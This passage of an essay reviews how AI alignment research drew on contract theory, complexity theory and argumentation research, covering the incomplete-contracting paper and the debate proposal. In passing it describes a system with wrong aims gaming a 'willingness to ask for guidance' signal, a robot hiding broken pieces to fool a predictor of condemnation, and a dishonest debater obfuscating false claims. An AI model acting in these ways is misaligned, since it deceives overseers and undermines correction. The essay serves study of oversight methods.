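An employer might accept this arrangement, but an uninformed overseer is less able to notice when the robot chooses a dangerous route. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the result as a tradeoff for designers, not as a reason to keep overseers ignorant. The result applies only if the robot weighs benefits and drawbacks in this way. A developer may be able to train the robot to study the building regardless.

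They also borrowed the economics of signaling, which explains how an applicant can reveal her ability by doing something that would be harder for a weaker applicant. An AI system with the wrong aims would lose more from human correction than one with the right aims, so willingness to ask for guidance might be a sign of good aims. But they point out that a system could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with people and never about those on which it disagrees.

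### How norms and courts fill the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took their main example from Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When a vase is later in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms, paid for each box and told nothing about vases, would walk around the vase.

She does so because the written agreement is only part of the contract. A court might order her to pay for the vase, other customers might hear about it, or she might feel ashamed. Lawyers call the unwritten obligations implied terms. She can work them out because she knows what the people around her would condemn.

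Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving the robot a list of such norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the injured people might believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to predict how the community would judge an action in the circumstances, and to count predicted condemnation against the action.

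Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box by the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 9 for going around the vase. It subtracts 100 points multiplied by the chance that people would condemn its action. If that chance is 90% for breaking an ordinary vase, the direct route scores −80 and the robot goes around. If the box contains urgent medical supplies, the detour might be worth nothing and the chance of condemnation only 2%. The direct route then scores 8, so the robot breaks the vase.

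The weak point is that the robot's prediction is another proxy. If the robot predicts how people will react to what they see, it can do well by hiding the broken pieces. It would have to predict what people would say if they knew everything, and training could still find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as acceptable. The human mover already has a conscience, so her employer didn't have to build one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed a research program and left others to build such a system.

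### Debate and the complexity of problems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To help a person judge an answer too complicated for her to check, the paper proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides and that she decide which one won.

Complexity theorists call an amount of time or memory polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P, which take polynomial time. If someone gives her a solution to check, she can handle the problems in the class NP, just as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve. The class PSPACE contains problems that need only polynomial memory but may take an extremely long time. Theorists believe PSPACE is much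 larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE if two perfect debaters argue before her. For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a chess position within ten moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the next ten moves on each side could go more than 10²⁹ ways. The judge can't examine them all, but she can ask the first debater to play White and the second to play Black. She then sees a single game of at most 20 turns and only has to recognize checkmate.

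The claim that White can force checkmate means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. In the debate, the first debater chooses White's moves, because the claim requires only that a good one exists, and the second chooses Black's replies, because the claim must hold for all of them. A perfect first debater wins if the claim is true, but if it is false, a perfect opponent finds the reply that refutes it.

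This passes the test for an import, since without the theorem Irving and colleagues would have had much less reason to expect that a weak judge could supervise much stronger systems. But the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on the final step. They acknowledged that it leaves out many important considerations and that nobody yet knew whether debate would work with human judges. In their only experiment, a weak classifier that saw six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

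### The research on argument that the paper missed

*Alignment Gaps* criticizes the debate paper for ignoring about two decades of research on formal argument. Researchers in that field treat a dialogue as a game with exact rules for which moves are legal, such as asserting, challenging or conceding a claim, who may make them and when, and how the dialogue ends. They have also studied how good strategies differ between persuasion, negotiation and deliberation.

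A related branch, abstract argumentation, represents only which arguments attack which others, not their content. Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge is safe, a critic replies that it has a crack, and the engineer answers that the crack is only in the paint. Nothing attacks the engineer's answer, so it defeats the critic's argument, and the claim that the bridge is safe survives. If the critic then produces a scan showing a crack in the steel, the scan defeats the engineer's answer, the critic's argument stands again, and the claim falls.

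These tools could have helped Irving and colleagues specify what a debater must answer and what happens if she ignores a challenge. They don't show whether training would make honesty the winning strategy, and a judge can't use an attack graph to determine whether the scan is genuine.

A 2003 paper by Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon is a more specific candidate for a missed result. They found that some formal disputes need exponentially many turns when a player may withdraw a line of argument and try another. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, in which perfect debaters never need a second attempt. But real debaters make mistakes, so a designer might want to let them withdraw arguments, and the 2003 result suggests that this could make debates far too long for a human judge.

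According to *Alignment Gaps*, other researchers later formalized AI debate with these tools, one group using a framework based on argumentation protocols and another using abstract argumentation for debates about moral questions. *Alignment Gaps* argues that Irving and colleagues could have studied such frameworks from the start. The later work shows that the tools fit the subject, so the complaint about credit is fair. That doesn't mean the 2018 paper repeated older results, because researchers who study dialogue games had not proposed training AI systems by debate or derived this guarantee for a human judge.

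The paper thus used one older field well and missed another, most likely because authors draw on fields they already know. Christiano had a background in theoretical computer science, where a result about PSPACE is familiar. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, already knew the literature on contracts, and the reference list of *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* includes six of her own works, the earliest from 1990. Readers can't assume that a paper that covers one older field thoroughly has also surveyed other related fields.

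### Whether these papers are typical

Defenders chose these papers as examples because the papers cite older fields, so they can't show how often AI safety papers in general cite older work.

Some authors also came from outside the community that critics have in mind. Varshney was a data scientist at IBM, and Hadfield already belonged to the field she was introducing to AI researchers. Their papers show that the connections to older fields were available by 2018, but give little evidence of whether researchers who published mainly on forums used them.

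Researchers who cite older work well in one paper may not do so in the next. Christiano and Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which has 170 references, but two years later they left the research on argument out of the debate paper. Chris Olah also helped write *Concrete Problems*, and his 2020 work on polysemantic neurons cited none of the research on entanglement. These cases count against the idea that safety researchers simply either respect older fields or despise them.

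Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older work on the safety of technology. They based this largely on the papers' subjects, comparing, for example, research on keeping learning systems within safe limits to control theory. But critics also say that the subjects are similar to those of older fields. The similarity supports the citation reply only if the AI safety researchers acknowledged it, and the review did not measure whether they did. It also excluded forum posts and most preprints, where critics find many of their examples.

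A fair test would use a random sample of early AI safety papers and influential forum posts. Specialists in economics, security and other fields would name the older results closest to each one, without seeing its references. Other readers would then check whether it cited those results and whether it named, borrowed or imported them. Until somebody does this, pointing to citations in early papers can defend those papers but not the field as a whole.

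### What later researchers did with the imports

The idea borrowed from complexity theory has led to the most further work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identified a serious limit of the 2018 theorem, which is that the honest debater might need exponentially many steps to find the right arguments. In the chess example, the judge watches only 20 turns, but the player may have to search a vast number of games to choose them. The paper introduces new forms of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. These also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

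In 2025 the same three researchers, with others, published another form of debate to handle obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a dishonest debater might split a false claim into 100 plausible parts without anyone, including the debater, knowing which part is wrong. An honest opponent who can only guess would then pick the wrong part 1% of the time.

Complexity theorists have joined AI safety research. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites Ilan Newman's 1991 result on random bits in communication, and Newman is one of the paper's authors.

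But some of the older field's best-known results don't transfer. Theorists proved around 1990 that a weak verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover, which would make the second debater unnecessary. The proof rewrites a computation as algebra, and nobody knows how to do that with a person's judgment. Debate researchers therefore need proofs that still work when one step is asking a human. Complexity theorists say such proofs "relativize", and in 2025 Irving and Simon Marshall published a forum post called *The need to relativise in debate*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites that post along with the earlier papers on debate.

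*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines research on debate with the safety case, a tool from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and companies have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The paper sketches one for an AI system trained through debate, which helps show what would have to be true for debate to keep people safe.

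There is less evidence that researchers have built on the ideas imported from contract theory. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) repeats the analogy between incomplete contracts and flawed rewards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites both the contracts paper and the debate paper, but a citation doesn't show that it uses their results. Economists have also begun to write about alignment. In 2026 Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris published *Mechanism design for alignment and control*, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites alongside the work from complexity theory.
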